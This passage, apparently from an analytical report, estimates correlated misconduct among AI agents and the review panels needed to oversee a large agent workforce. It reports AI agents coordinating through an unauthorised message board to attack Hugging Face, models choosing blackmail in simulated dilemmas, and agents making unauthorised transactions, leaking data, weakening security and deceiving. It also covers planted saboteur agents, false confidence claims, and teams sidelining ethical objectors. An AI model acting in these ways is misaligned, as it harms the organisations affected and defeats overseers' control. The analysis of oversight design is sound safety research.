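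The formula describes two copies that face the same temptation, but a reviewer usually doesn't face the same temptation as the author. An author stuck on an impossible problem has a reason to cheat, while the reviewer's task may be easy, and the reviewer gains nothing by approving the result unless it wants the same outcome as the author. The correlation between their misbehavior could therefore be well below θ. But a reviewer that reads the author's justification for cheating may find it as persuasive as the author did.

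### Simulated dilemmas

The highest values of θ come from fictional scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in 2025, gave models the role of a company's AI agent and confronted them with a dilemma. According to Anthropic's later summary, models from the leading developers took harmful actions in scenarios that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. In one scenario, one model made the same harmful choice in most of its runs.

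If a model misbehaves in 80% of runs of a scenario, two copies facing that scenario will both misbehave 64% of the time, and the correlation between them (ρ) will be close to 0.8, provided such scenarios are rare. A second copy would provide almost no protection in that scenario. The scenarios were artificial, though, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misconduct in the original blackmail tests.

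That progress may not carry over to other situations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly. Poor generalisation affects ρ in two ways. It makes copies in different contexts behave less alike, so a copy that misbehaves while writing code may be reliable when it reviews an invoice. But if the training did not carry over to a particular context, every copy in that context has the same gap.

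### Agents in contact with one another

Many agents misbehaved together in a real incident in July 2026. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of them to work separately on a difficult hacking test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 found one another through an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI's premises by two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026) gives the same counts for the week of 7 to 13 July.

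The formula for ρ applies here too, with contact taking the place of a tempting task. θ was 700 out of 1,200, or 58%. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents, c was 6%, and the correlation between two agents that were both in contact with the group, or both outside it, was about 0.57. If OpenAI ran 50,000, the correlation was about 0.58, so the uncertainty about the total hardly matters. Both values are higher than the 0.3 for launch officers at the same missile base, though the agent and missile base cases both became famous because so many took part.

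It is hard to tell how much of the correlation came from a shared disposition and how much from the messages. Agents outside the group took no part, so contact evidently mattered, but it would have achieved little if most of the agents had refused. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their test, and nearly all of them still joined it, according to The Standard's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*. About 500 agents stayed out, so the agents did not all act alike, although some of those 500 may never have been asked.

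OpenAI's later tests suggest that willingness to contact other agents varies greatly between models. On similar problems, 43% of sampled Sol runs included speculation about other agents and whether Sol could reach them. Astra considered contacting other agents in under 4% of runs and arguably tried to in 0.2%. Anthropic's models have also misbehaved in hacking exercises. Anthropic found that each incident involved a single instance that never tried to coordinate with other agents, though this is reassuring only if there were other agents it could have reached.

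### Sibling models

An organisation might hope to lower ρ by using a smaller or older model from the same developer as the reviewer. The workplace tests in the Astra system card allow a rough check. They cover Sol's two smaller siblings, Terra and Luna, and give a separate rate for each kind of misconduct. These are the rates without the policy on when to ask the user:

| Kind of misconduct | Luna | Terra | Sol | Astra |
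|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 33.5% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Leaking data | 15.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 15.6% | 10.6% | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Weakening security | 7.3% | 4.7% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Destructive actions | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Disrupting a service | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

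The three sibling models have much the same weaknesses. If the seven kinds of task were equally common, and Luna and Sol misbehaved independently within each kind, both would misbehave on 2.5% of tasks. That is about twice the 1.2% expected if they were independent across all tasks, and it gives a ρ of 0.14. The same method gives 0.15 for two copies of Sol. Judging only by these categories, Luna is therefore hardly better than a second copy of Sol as a check on Sol.

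The correlation between Sol and Astra is 0.07. It is lower partly because Astra misbehaves much less often than Sol, which limits how high the correlation can be. All these values are probably too low, because the calculation ignores differences in how tempting tasks of the same kind are.

Sibling models may share traits because they are trained on similar data, or because a developer trains one on another's output. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues discovered an odd form of the second process, *subliminal learning*, and published it in 2025 and then in *Nature* in April 2026. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed everything except numbers from its output and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to name the teacher's.

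Misalignment can spread in the same way. Nature Asia reports that student models trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher produced harmful output, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations. The transfer occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, such as GPT-4.1. Nature Asia adds that the mechanism is unclear and that the traits studied were simple ones, such as a favourite animal or tree.

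The effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it in smaller models with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to it instead of changing all of it. The effect was strong only for some sizes of addition, and it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on context. Training raised the share of answers in which one student named the wolf from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the share was only 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard introductory prompt used during training. They could not examine the OpenAI models in which the effect had first appeared, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

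Subliminal learning requires training, so running instances cannot pass a trait to each other just by exchanging messages. It matters when a developer trains a sibling or successor on one model's output, because the new model may inherit a flaw that no one can see in the data. If it does, and one of the two models reviews the other's work, their dispositions would be correlated even though they have different names, sizes and tasks.

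### Models from different developers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes. They used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

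On the 71-model leaderboard, every question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

A reviewer is less useful when it shares the author's mistakes, because it will approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Suppose a reviewer is wrong on 20% of questions, independently of whether the author is wrong. If its wrong answers were random choices among three, it would make the same mistake as the author on 6.7% of the questions the author gets wrong. If the two gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, that figure would be 12%. Kim and colleagues saw this effect in models used as judges, which overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves,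 especially those from their own company or family.

Using models from different companies reduced agreement only a little. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. On the smaller leaderboard, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. More accurate models therefore tended to share mistakes even when they came from different companies.

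Some models that look independent give almost identical answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these. They agreed even more often across all questions, so one was right and the other wrong on fewer than 0.13% of them. That implies a ρ above 0.99. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A company would have gained almost no diversity by buying both.

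Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that screened the same applicants for the same job. Each employer used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had ranked applicants independently. By this measure, the 20 employers were equivalent to fewer than six independent ones. Part of the agreement was presumably correct, since some applicants are unsuitable.

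The agreement rate is not the same as ρ, because it starts from questions that both models got wrong and leaves out how often that happens. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure closer to it. They began with *error consistency*, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong (c_obs) with how often that would happen by chance (c_exp):

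k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so c_exp, the agreement expected by chance, is 82%. If c_obs, the observed agreement, is 90%, k is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. When two models are equally accurate, k is exactly the correlation ρ between their errors. Goel and colleagues refined k into a measure called CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

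They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for each model's actual accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

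The researchers also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with the models in its band from other developers. Harder questions explained only a little of the increase in similarity, and using a different architecture did not seem enough to prevent it. If the trend has continued, the most capable models an organisation can buy as reviewers are also the most likely to miss errors that the author missed.

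Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and relied mainly on multiple-choice questions. The 2026 experiments on AI-written programs had similar results. Mixed groups gained more from voting than groups from one model, but programs from several companies' models shared a geometry mistake. Mixing developers therefore reduces the correlation between errors, but much of it remains.

Misconduct may follow a different pattern from errors, because developers train for honesty in different ways. Two models can share a misconception about geometry and still differ in whether they would hide a failed test. But when METR studied agents from four companies, it found that deception and overstepping were routine on hard tasks, which suggests that similar training rewards have produced a similar weakness. A reviewer from another company is therefore unlikely to be wholly independent of the model it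 reviews in how it misbehaves.

### Estimates of ρ for AI agents

These estimates are for misconduct by two agents that face the same situation:

| Relationship | Working value of ρ | Plausible range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 0.4 | 0.2–0.6 | Inferred from measured rates in tests and one incident |
| Sibling models | 0.2 | 0.1–0.5 | Low end inferred from measured rates, the rest a guess |
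| Different developers' models | 0.1 | 0–0.3 | A guess, since the measurements concern errors |

The range of ρ for copies comes from the values of θ, which were 22% for the model that misbehaved in response to a coding cue, 55% for Sol on the hacking problems and 58% for the agents on the message board. Fictional dilemmas can push ρ higher, and it should be lower when the reviewer doesn't face the author's temptation. Nobody has measured ρ for misconduct directly by running pairs of agents on a large, realistic set of tasks, so even the figures for copies depend on the assumption that tempting situations are rare and that the model behaves well otherwise.

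With p at 0.1%, two independent agents would both misbehave on one task in a million. The rate would be about one in 2,500 for two copies of the same model (ρ = 0.4), about one in 5,000 for siblings (ρ = 0.2), and about one in 10,000 for models from different developers (ρ = 0.1). Replacing a copy with another developer's model therefore reduces joint misconduct by a factor of about four. This is a useful reduction, but much smaller than the factor of 400 that independence would give.

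For copies doing unrelated tasks without contact, the correlation ρ could be close to zero on most days, because they seldom face the same incentive to misbehave at the same time. But a flaw that affects every task, such as a hidden disposition in a new release, could make all the copies misbehave together, like a common-cause failure in the beta-factor model. The probability of such a flaw can't be estimated from counts of misconduct within one release. It has to be estimated across releases, and there are few of them. Even 30 releases without such a flaw would give 95% confidence only that fewer than about one release in ten has one, assuming developers would have noticed it.

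## Teams of language-model agents with faulty members: the experiments

Misconduct rates for single agents give a rough estimate of p, but they don't show what happens to a team when one of its members is bad. To find out, researchers have planted faulty or malicious agents in small teams. The researchers choose the number of bad members, so these experiments measure how much damage a given number does, not how often that number would occur.

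### One faulty agent in chains, flat teams and hierarchies

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an early comparison of team structures, tested six existing multi-agent systems with one faulty agent in each. The teams had two to five members, ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and worked on programming, arithmetic puzzles with hidden traps, translation, and judging which of two texts was better. To make an agent faulty, the researchers either rewrote its instructions so that it would make inconspicuous mistakes or altered its messages directly, by default introducing errors into a fifth of the lines in each message.

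Scores out of 100 fell by 23.7 points in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next and gets nothing back. They fell by 10.5 points in flat teams, where all members talk to one another as equals, and by 5.5 in hierarchical teams, where one agent sits above others who discuss the task.

The faulty share of the team does not explain this ranking. The faulty agent made up only 20% of one five-member chain but half of one two-member flat team. In the chains, the faulty agent wrote the code. In the hierarchical teams, the agent at the top saw several attempts at the same problem and could choose a sound one. The size of the gaps is uncertain because each structure was represented by only two systems. One chain and one flat team also did only programming, the task on which performance fell most.

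Scores fell by 22.6 points in programming, 9.9 in arithmetic, 5.4 in judging texts and 4.7 in translation. A single wrong line can break a program, whereas a translation's score hardly changes if one word is badly chosen. In the two most vulnerable systems, Huang and colleagues recovered up to 96.4% of the loss by adding an inspector to correct messages and telling every agent to challenge what it received, but the inspector itself was never faulty.

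Some teams tolerate a saboteur because they compromise. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams ranked items by their usefulness for surviving on the Moon or at sea, while one member pushed the worst possible ranking. The saboteur hardly worsened the teams' results. The researchers think discussion diluted the saboteur's ranking, just as it diluted experts' knowledge in their other tests. Teams that tolerate a saboteur in this way therefore also make poor use of their best member.

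The harm a saboteur does can depend more on its job and permissions than on its share of the team. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* reports a small experiment in which six copies of a small OpenAI coding model carried out a computational study of random networks. In six of the 11 runs, one of the six agents had secret instructions that presented five distortions of the data as scientific standards. In one run where the saboteur ran one of the three simulations, an auditor read its code and caught the distortion, and the team left out that part of the study. When the saboteur did the analysis, the auditor objected to an undocumented transformation but signed off once the saboteur documented it. When the saboteur was itself the auditor, it repeatedly rewrote the other agents' code, and the final data were corrupt. Six runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome would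 occur.

### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a much higher tolerance. The researchers connected seven agents in networks of various shapes, made between one and six of them "malicious", and let them exchange answers. With six malicious agents, the groups still got seven to nine of ten school arithmetic problems right. That tolerance seems far beyond the one-third limit for Byzantine faults.

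"Malicious" is misleading here. According to the paper's appendix, the six agents were an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with the same helpful instructions as the seventh agent, GPT-4o-mini. They were trying to solve the problems and often succeeded. Before any discussion, at least 63% of the seven agents' arithmetic answers were right, or about 4.4 out of seven per question. Even if the stronger agent never made a mistake, the other six must have been right at least about 57% of the time.

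The weaker agents also changed their answers when they saw better ones. In one network of seven agents, 87% of the agents' final answers were right. Six real traitors would have stuck to wrong answers, so at most one agent (14%) could have finished with the right answer.

The other main task used XSTest, a set of questions designed to reveal whether a model refuses harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. On these questions the weaker agents were mostly wrong at first, and the result depended heavily on the shape of the network:

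| Network, with six weaker agents | Arithmetic: agents right at first | Arithmetic: group right at end | Safety: agents right at first | Safety: group right at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, stronger agent in the centre | 64% | 90% | 34% | 90% |
| All connected | 63% | 90% | 27% | 80% |
| Layers | 69% | 70% | 33% | 90% |
| Random links | 70% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Tree | 67% | 70% | 33% | 30% |
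| Chain | 63% | 70% | 23% | 20% |
| Star, weaker agent in the centre | 71% | 80% | 23% | 10% |

Each question is worth ten points, so small differences mean little, but the two star networks differ by 80 points on the safety questions. When the stronger agent was in the centre, every other agent received its answer directly, whereas only the central agent did when the stronger agent was at the edge.

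These results are consistent with the one-third bound, which concerns guaranteeing that loyal members agree whatever the traitors do. A lieutenant can learn the commander's order only from what others tell him, whereas an agent can solve an arithmetic problem, or check someone else's solution, without trusting anyone. Zheng and colleagues also measured average accuracy, which can be high even if a determined adversary could make the group fail.

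### Why checkable answers raise the tolerance

Suppose each honest member of a team of seven independently finds the right answer 80% of the time, and every bad member backs a wrong answer. The team needs four right answers for a majority if nobody can check them, but only one if a trusted member can recognise a right answer.

| Bad members out of seven | Majority vote is right | Trusted checker finds a right answer |
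|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 73.7% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 0% | 99.2% |
| 6 | 0% | 80.0% |

A team with a checker can tolerate a large majority of bad members, but only if the checker is honest and competent and the check covers everything that matters. Tests can show that a program gives the right outputs on the inputs tried, but not that it has no backdoor. Someone must also have produced a right answer for the checker to find. Programs are easy to test, yet programming suffered most in the teams that Huang and colleagues studied, probably in part because some of those teams had only one agent writing code and so had no sound version to fall back on.

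### False claims of confidence

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a method for groups where most answers are wrong. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. When the researchers estimated confidence from the models' internal activity, groups got all ten questions right even though six of the seven agents started with wrong answers. When they instead asked the agents how confident they were, groups got only two to four of the ten safety questions right.

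This method depends on bad agents reporting their confidence honestly. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested it with an adversary that gave wrong answers and claimed to be 100% confident. Four strong agents, two weak ones and the adversary, all connected, worked on 100 fairly hard mathematics problems. The strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 50%.

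In Lee and colleagues' alternative, each agent grades the others' answers itself. It discards up to three answers that it grades below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. On the same problems, the strong agents' accuracy fell only from 81% to 78%. In another test, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol worked alongside three adversaries on contest mathematics. The Sol agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 93% when they did their own grading, and to 10% with the confidence method.

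The Sol agents tolerated three adversaries out of seven, or 43%, well above one third, because they could check the answers. They would have done even better by ignoring the other agents, since all of the Sol agents had been right before the discussion began. Grading also requires many more calls to a model. Seven agents and six rounds take 91 calls for each question, compared with seven if the agents answer separately. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of adversary, in teams of seven or nine, and that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers from its neighbours.

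### Groups that reach no decision

Bad members can also stop a group from deciding anything. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each honest agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent sent a proposal and a short justification to all the others, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

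Even without bad agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16. Telling the larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, that there might be bad agents, rather than that there were none, lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The researchers then added between one and four bad agents to eight honest ones. Even one bad agent sharply reduced the success rate. Nearly all the failures occurred because the group ran out of time; it rarely settled on a wrong number. With four bad agents, all eight honest ones had to vote to stop, so the game could continue if just one of them didn't.

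These adversaries were weaker than the traitors in the Byzantine generals problem, because they had to send everyone the same message. Even so, the groups fell far short of what the theory allows. The theory assumes that honest members follow a fixed procedure, but these agents had to improvise one. In the runs without bad agents, they could have agreed after one exchange by all switching to the lowest number proposed. An organisation can avoid much of this problem by counting votes with ordinary software instead of asking agents to negotiate. Both models were small, so stronger ones might negotiate better.

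Suspicion can also reduce a team's output. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) reports on 720 episodes of a cooking game in which four copies of one model made soup together in real time. In most episodes one player misbehaved, for example by promising to do one thing and doing another. The other players usually named the culprit, but this did not always help. The most damaging culprit left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables. Teams named it in 97% of episodes but also explained what was going wrong in only 31%.

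Telling players to identify whoever was causing a breakdown helped against this kind of bad member, but it cut the output of teams with no bad member by 37.5%. If the fraction of misaligned instances, p, is 0.1%, at least 99.6% of four-agent teams have no bad member, so nearly all of that lost output would bring no benefit.

### Teams that misbehave without a planted member

A team can do harm even if nobody has planted a bad agent in it. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same work to a single agent and to a team built from the same model. In each of the 12 scenarios, business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting tasks that called for a business plan and drew on American enforcement actions, such as a case against a lender that had discriminated between borrowers. The other two were software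 tasks, one to build a news recommender when the most popular articles tended to be false, and the other to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the business plans, another model graded ethics on a seven-point scale, using Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents also refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Human raters who did not know which plans came from teams gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1 and teams 0.38.

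The transcripts suggest how this happened. An agent with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, tended to leave ethics out of its reasoning. Some agents raised concerns, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. The objectors had no veto, so the rest of the team worked around them.

The gap varied by model and scenario. With Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared for the business plans and the sepsis program but was unchanged for the news recommender. Two OpenAI models showed a gap in only some scenarios. The researchers also built 90 random organisations of three to 16 agents and varied the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics. Ethics scores fell as that share rose. However, the analysis fitted a straight line, which cannot show whether there is a threshold beyond which scores drop sharply.

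A follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, who dealt only with the manager. In the sepsis task, treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. With 28 cases among the 100 test patients, it was impossible to do both. Catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, or half the cases at most.

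Teams built from Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only one and five points for two less capable models. For the news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17 points. A good result on one task is weak evidence about how teams of the same model will behave on another.

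The main cause of the gap in the sepsis task seems to have been that each coder left safety to somebody else. Sagan feared that extra guards would do the same. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be too high, because the model that searched the transcripts for these behaviours had been given the outcome of each run. The same differences explained much less of the gap in the news task.

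Code review among the coders did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder who was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any file.

The value of p measured on a single agent can therefore be far too low for the same model in a team. Dividing the work gives every coder the same reason to overlook the harm, so it can be a shared cause of failure even if the model usually behaves well alone.

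### From small teams to a large workforce

Most planted agents are crude. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common test in which the bad agents' instructions begin "Answer a lie to the following question". An agent that lies every time is easier to discover than one that works well for months and misbehaves once, when the stakes are high, so the experiments probably overstate how many bad members a team can tolerate. In another respect they may understate it, because the bad agents in the number game were there only to prevent agreement, whereas most of the misconduct that companies have reported came from agents trying to finish a task. Such agents would have little reason to obstruct their colleagues.

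The tasks are also short, and many have answers that an agent can check. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions or lie dormant in a model's training. Judging whether a business plan is ethical or a colleague's research is sound is less like arithmetic than like the safety questions, on which some groups did very badly.

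These teams had at most 16 members, and their membership was fixed. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works, points out that a tolerable fraction means little if agents can create other agents while they work. If one bad member of a team of ten starts ten copies of itself, the bad share rises from 10% to 55%. A large workforce therefore needs rules about who may create new members and whether those new members may vote.

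The teams in these experiments usually run on one model, or on two when the researchers want weak and strong members. The honest members therefore tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems, as Yang and colleagues warn.

### Varying the bad fraction and the correlation together

The experiments measure the chance f(k) that a team fails when it has k bad members. The overall chance of failure also depends on how often each value of k occurs:

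P(team fails) = sum over k of P(k bad members) × f(k).

The untrustworthy fraction p and the correlation ρ determine P(k). Suppose that p is 10%, each team has ten members, and a team fails when at least six of them are bad. Then 0.015% of teams fail if members are independent, about 0.9% if ρ is 0.1, about 6% if ρ is 0.4, and 10% if ρ is 1. The middle two figures assume that the rate of bad members varies between teams according to a beta distribution, which is a standard choice. An experiment that puts exactly one bad agent in every team cannot show this effect of correlation.

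f(k) may also depend on how similar the members are, so calculation alone is not enough. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring this effect. Three agents debated hard mathematics problems for five rounds, and one had instructions to argue for a wrong answer. When all three were copies of Llama-3.1-70B, at least one honest agent abandoned its correct answer on 31% of the problems that both honest agents had initially got right. Replacing one honest Llama with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, cut this rate to 6%. When the Llama agents were replaced with GPT-4.1, the same change cut the rate from 9% to 5%.

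The improvement may come from ability as much as from diversity. In debates with no bad agent, replacing one Llama with gpt-oss raised the honest agents' final accuracy from 42% to 71%, so gpt-oss may have been better at mathematics. A fairer test would use two models of equal ability.

When the newcomer, gpt-oss, was the bad member and argued for wrong answers, the honest agents' accuracy fell to 22%. Adding it raised accuracy by 29 percentage points if it was honest and lowered it by 20 if it was bad, so adding it raised expected accuracy as long as the chance that it was bad was below about 59%. Few organisations would buy a model with nearly that high a chance of being bad, but the calculation covers only wrong answers, not other harm that a bad agent could do with its access.

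Nilayam and colleagues never put more than one bad agent in a team of three, so they varied the mix of models but not the share of bad agents within contaminated teams. Varying both would also test defences that rely on an honest majority. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) proposed one such defence in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*. It picks the answer closest in meaning to a sufficiently large subset of the others. It withstood every attack they tried, but a flaw shared by several agents could leave a team without an honest majority.

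No published experiment appears to have varied p and ρ together. Researchers could do so by building 1,000 teams of ten for each combination, using members of similar ability from one, two or five model families. They could train a hidden disposition into some of the models, rather than ordering agents to lie, and control which members see the cue that triggers it. Sending one cue to every copy would raise ρ, and sending the cues separately would lower it without changing p. At a p of 10%, about nine of the 1,000 teams would have a bad majority if ρ were 0.1, but probably none would if members were independent.

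## How oversight of 10,000 agents would have to grow with the untrustworthy fraction

The team experiments stopped at 16 agents, so the oversight needed for a much larger workforce has to be estimated by calculation. We assume an organisation with 10,000 AI agents, where k other agents review each critical act before an agent carries it out. A critical act is one that is potentially damaging and can't be undone. The organisation wants at most one wrongly approved act per million harmful attempts. k depends on the untrustworthy fraction p, the voting rule and whether the reviewers fail independently.

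### The assumptions

Every input is an assumption:

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Workforce | 10,000 agents, each taking 125 actions a day |
| Critical acts | 0.8% of actions, or 10,000 a day |
| Untrustworthy fraction p | Between 0.1% and 45% |
| Untrustworthy reviewers | Approve every harmful act and reject every legitimate one |
| Trustworthy reviewers | Never make a mistake |
| Independence | One agent's trustworthiness is no guide to another's |
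| Assignment | Ordinary software picks the reviewers at random |
| Target | One wrong approval per million harmful attempts |

The 0.8% is the share of actions that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed 998,481 actions by its customers' agents. A Claude model judged which actions were irreversible, and the data cover only one company's customers. Agents that take more actions would need proportionally more review. The assumptions of perfect competence and independence are unrealistic, and later calculations drop them.

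### When any reviewer can veto

Suppose an act goes ahead only if all k reviewers approve it. A harmful act then passes only if every reviewer is untrustworthy, which has probability p^k. Setting this equal to the target and solving for k gives

k = ln(target) / ln(p),

rounded up. At p = 3%, for example, k is −13.8 / −3.5, or 3.9, so the organisation needs four reviewers.

| Untrustworthy fraction p | Reviewers needed (k) | Legitimate acts blocked |
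|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3 | 3% |
| 3% | 4 | 11% |
| 10% | 6 | 47% |
| 30% | 12 | 99% |

The number of reviewers needed per act grows slowly with the untrustworthy fraction, only quadrupling as the fraction rises from 1% to 30%. But a single untrustworthy reviewer can block a legitimate act. If a fraction p of the workforce is untrustworthy and each act has k reviewers, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with both p and k. At 30%, the workforce can hardly do any critical work.

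An agent could resubmit a blocked act to a fresh panel. At p = 10%, a legitimate act would need 1.9 panels on average, which may be tolerable. At 30%, it would need 72 panels, or about 870 reviews. Each new panel would also give a harmful act another chance to pass, so the organisation would have to limit resubmissions.

Honest mistakes can matter more than dishonesty, as they probably did at Société Générale. If trustworthy reviewers independently miss 20% of harmful acts, then at p = 3% the organisation needs ten reviewers instead of four. Removing every untrustworthy agent would only reduce the number to nine.

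### When the majority decides

Untrustworthy reviewers can block far fewer legitimate acts if the organisation can overrule a few vetoes. At p = 3%, a panel of six that needs five approvals meets the target and blocks 1.2% of legitimate acts, compared with 11% for four reviewers who each have a veto. At p = 10%, a panel of ten that needs eight approvals blocks 7% instead of 47%.

A simple majority goes further. Untrustworthy reviewers must outnumber the others either to pass a harmful act or to block a legitimate one, so the target of one in a million covers both errors. These are the smallest panels with an odd number of members that meet it:

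| Untrustworthy fraction p | Majority panel |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 |
| 3% | 11 |
| 10% | 23 |
| 20% | 51 |
| 30% | 131 |
| 40% | about 555 |
| 45% | about 2,250 |

The steep rise near one half comes from chance variation in who sits on the panel. A panel of n has np untrustworthy members on average, which is n(½ − p) short of half. The actual number varies around that average with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). To keep the risk to one in a million, the gap must be about 4.75 standard deviations. For large panels this gives

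n ≈ 22.6 × p(1 − p) / (½ − p)².

Halving the distance between p and one half therefore roughly quadruples the required panel size. For example, the panel must be about four times as large when p is 45% as when it is 40%, and no panel is large enough when p is 50%.

At p = 30%, majority panels would need to do 1.31 million reviews a day, more than the 1.25 million actions the whole workforce takes. If each review counted as an action, the agents would spend more than half their time reviewing.

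### Committee sizes in blockchains

Some blockchains already use random committees, because having thousands of computers vote on everything would be slow. *DFINITY Technology Overview Series, Consensus System* (Hanke, Movahedi and Williams, 2018) gives committee sizes for a network of 10,000 members. Its mildest requirement allows a committee without an honest majority only about once in a trillion draws. Meeting it takes a committee of 111 if a fifth of the network is dishonest, 169 if a quarter is, and 405 if a third is. The size of the network hardly matters, since the last figure rises only to 423 when the network is unlimited in size.

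The voting rule matters much more. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) aims for about a one-in-a-million chance that a committee has too many dishonest members. If the committee needs only an honest majority, it must have 27 members when 12.5% of the network is dishonest and about 80 when 25% is. If dishonest members must stay below a third, as in the Byzantine generals problem, 25% is close to the limit and the committee needs more than 600 members. A majority is enough in the paper's design because trusted hardware stops members from sending different messages to different colleagues. An AI workforce could get a similar benefit by having ordinary software send every reviewer the same file and count the votes.

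An organisation must also allow for the number of panels it draws. In *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021), each committee has 240 members drawn from a network of 4,000, a third of which is malicious. A single committee has a malicious majority less than once in 35 million draws, but with up to 20 committees, the bound on the chance that at least one has a malicious majority rises to about one in 1.7 million. Drawing a fresh panel for each of 10,000 daily acts means 10,000 draws a day, though a panel with a malicious majority affects only one act. A standing panel is drawn only once, but if it has a malicious majority, it will approve every harmful act until someone replaces it.

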